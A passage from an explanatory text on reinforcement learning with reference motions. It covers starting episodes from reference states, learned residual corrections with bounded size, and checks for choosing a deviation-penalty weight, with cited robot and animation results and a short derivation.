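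They tested the policy on a four-legged robot in a university building, over two routes of just over 90 metres. The paths they supplied avoided stairs where possible, and the robot used them to stay out of corridors that would have involved more climbing. The main weakness they report is that the robot can't distinguish reliable paths from unreliable ones. It relies on every path equally, and how much it does so depends on the mix of good and bad paths in its training.

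### Starting from states along the reference

A reference contains states that the agent might take a very long time to reach by itself. If the designer can start episodes in those states, the agent learns what to do there without any penalty for leaving the path. The warehouse robot could begin some episodes 3 metres from the bay, close enough that even random commands will sometimes get it there, and others further back along the path.

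In *DeepMimic*, Peng and colleagues start each episode at a random moment in the reference recording. They explain that a backflip is hard to learn from the beginning because a character that can't land yet gets a lower return for jumping than for staying on its feet, so training discourages the jump. If the character sometimes starts in mid-air, it can learn to land before it learns to jump.

They tested the effect on four skills, starting each test at the beginning of the recording. Training from random moments in the recording raised the closeness score for a sideflip from 0.717 to 0.823, and the character learned a backflip that it had otherwise replaced with a hop. The scores for a spinning kick and a walk hardly changed. Most of these figures come from a single training run. All the characters also had an imitation reward, so the test doesn't show how well starting states would work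 with a task reward alone. Pula and colleagues' training from both ends, which did help, is closer to that case.

Changing the starting states does not change the best action in any state. But the agent still needs training episodes that start where it will start when deployed, because the best route may leave the reference immediately and pass through states the reference never visits. The method also requires a simulator or some other way to put the agent in a chosen state.

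A poor reference can supply impossible starting states, such as a pose from which any character would fall. Ma and colleagues therefore gradually replaced the recorded states with ones the character had reached during training, favouring those with a high expected return. In the sharp turns of a break dance, the starting states ended up far from the recording. The team also started more episodes in the parts of a motion where the expected return was lowest, which helped with difficult dances and flips but not with a simple turn.

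### Learning a correction

If a controller can already follow the reference, the agent can learn what to add to the controller's commands, as Bora's humanoid did for the repaired leg lift. The agent then starts with reasonable behaviour and doesn't need a penalty to keep it near the reference. Ma and colleagues also used this structure and found that without it a character could not learn a motion that included a long still pose. The character's state barely changes during such a pose, so it gives the policy little information about which part of the motion comes next.

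If the agent's correction to the reference can be any size, the agent can still produce any command, and the best policy for the task remains available. Designers usually limit the correction for safety, which rules out any behaviour beyond the limit. The limit then restricts deviation from the reference, as a penalty weight does, and the designer has to choose it just as carefully.

*Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow* compares three limits on the correction to its microscopic robot's motion, with one training run and 20 test episodes for each. When the correction could be at most 5% of the robot's top speed, the robot succeeded in 10% of episodes and covered 30% of the curve on average. That limit allowed corrections of up to 2.5 pixels per second, while the liquid could flow at up to 10.8. With a limit of 15%, the robot covered the whole curve.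 With a limit of 30%, it succeeded in 85% of episodes. The paper attributes the failures to occasional overcorrection, although three failures in 20 episodes could also be due to chance.

An agent with a learned correction is still tied to the reference if the reward penalises deviation, as it does for this robot. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* likewise trains its correction on the same tracking reward as the original policy, so the correction mainly improves tracking.

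### Checks a designer can run

Whichever method designers choose, they should record the task return separately from the return that includes the penalty or other guidance. The combined return may rise only because the agent is getting closer to the reference. If designers also record the total deviation $D$, they can see whether the task return or the deviation is changing.

The designer should score the reference by playing it back in the simulator and adding up the task reward it earns. Playing it back also tests whether the reference is feasible. If it is, a fully trained agent should earn at least as much task reward, by the same argument that made HEPO's constraint redundant. An agent that earns less hasn't found the best policy for its reward, and the designer should check the training first. This comparison covers only the task reward used in training. If that reward omits arriving,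 a car can score higher than the reference without ever arriving.

A high score for the agent doesn't show that the reference is good, so the designer should also look for a better route that departs from the reference. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent demonstrators whose controls forced them to move a robot slowly and in separate stages. On a real pick-and-place task, an agent that imitated the demonstrations took 100 seconds, while one that could depart from them took 12.

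Once the designer has written down a better route $\tau$, a short calculation gives the weight at which the penalty cancels its advantage over the reference $\hat\tau$:

$$\lambda = \frac{J(\tau) - J(\hat\tau)}{D(\tau)}.$$

On the grid, the straight route is 4 steps shorter than the reference but has a squared deviation of 14, so the reference scores higher at any penalty weight above $4/14$, or about 0.29. This calculation applies Knox and colleagues' ranking test to the penalty weight and requires no training.

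The last check is to train agents with several values of $\lambda$, including zero. Let $J_1$ and $D_1$ be the task return and deviation of the best policy at a weight $\lambda_1$, and $J_2$ and $D_2$ those at a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

$$J_1 - \lambda_1 D_1 \ge J_2 - \lambda_1 D_2, \qquad J_2 - \lambda_2 D_2 \ge J_1 - \lambda_2 D_1.$$

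Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(D_1 - D_2) \ge 0$, so $D_1 \ge D_2$, and the first inequality then gives $J_1 \ge J_2$. So with perfect learning, a larger weight can never improve the task return. If the measured task return rises with $\lambda$ by more than chance would explain, the penalty is helping the agent to learn, and fading it or using it as a potential may work even better. If the task return falls, the penalty may be shifting the optimum or hindering exploration, and calculating the returns of a few routes by hand can help to distinguish these causes.

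The weights should cover a wide range, because the change can be abrupt. Wang and colleagues gave their grid agent a plain distance penalty with weights of 1, 20 and 25. At 25, the agent's return moved away from the task optimum during training.
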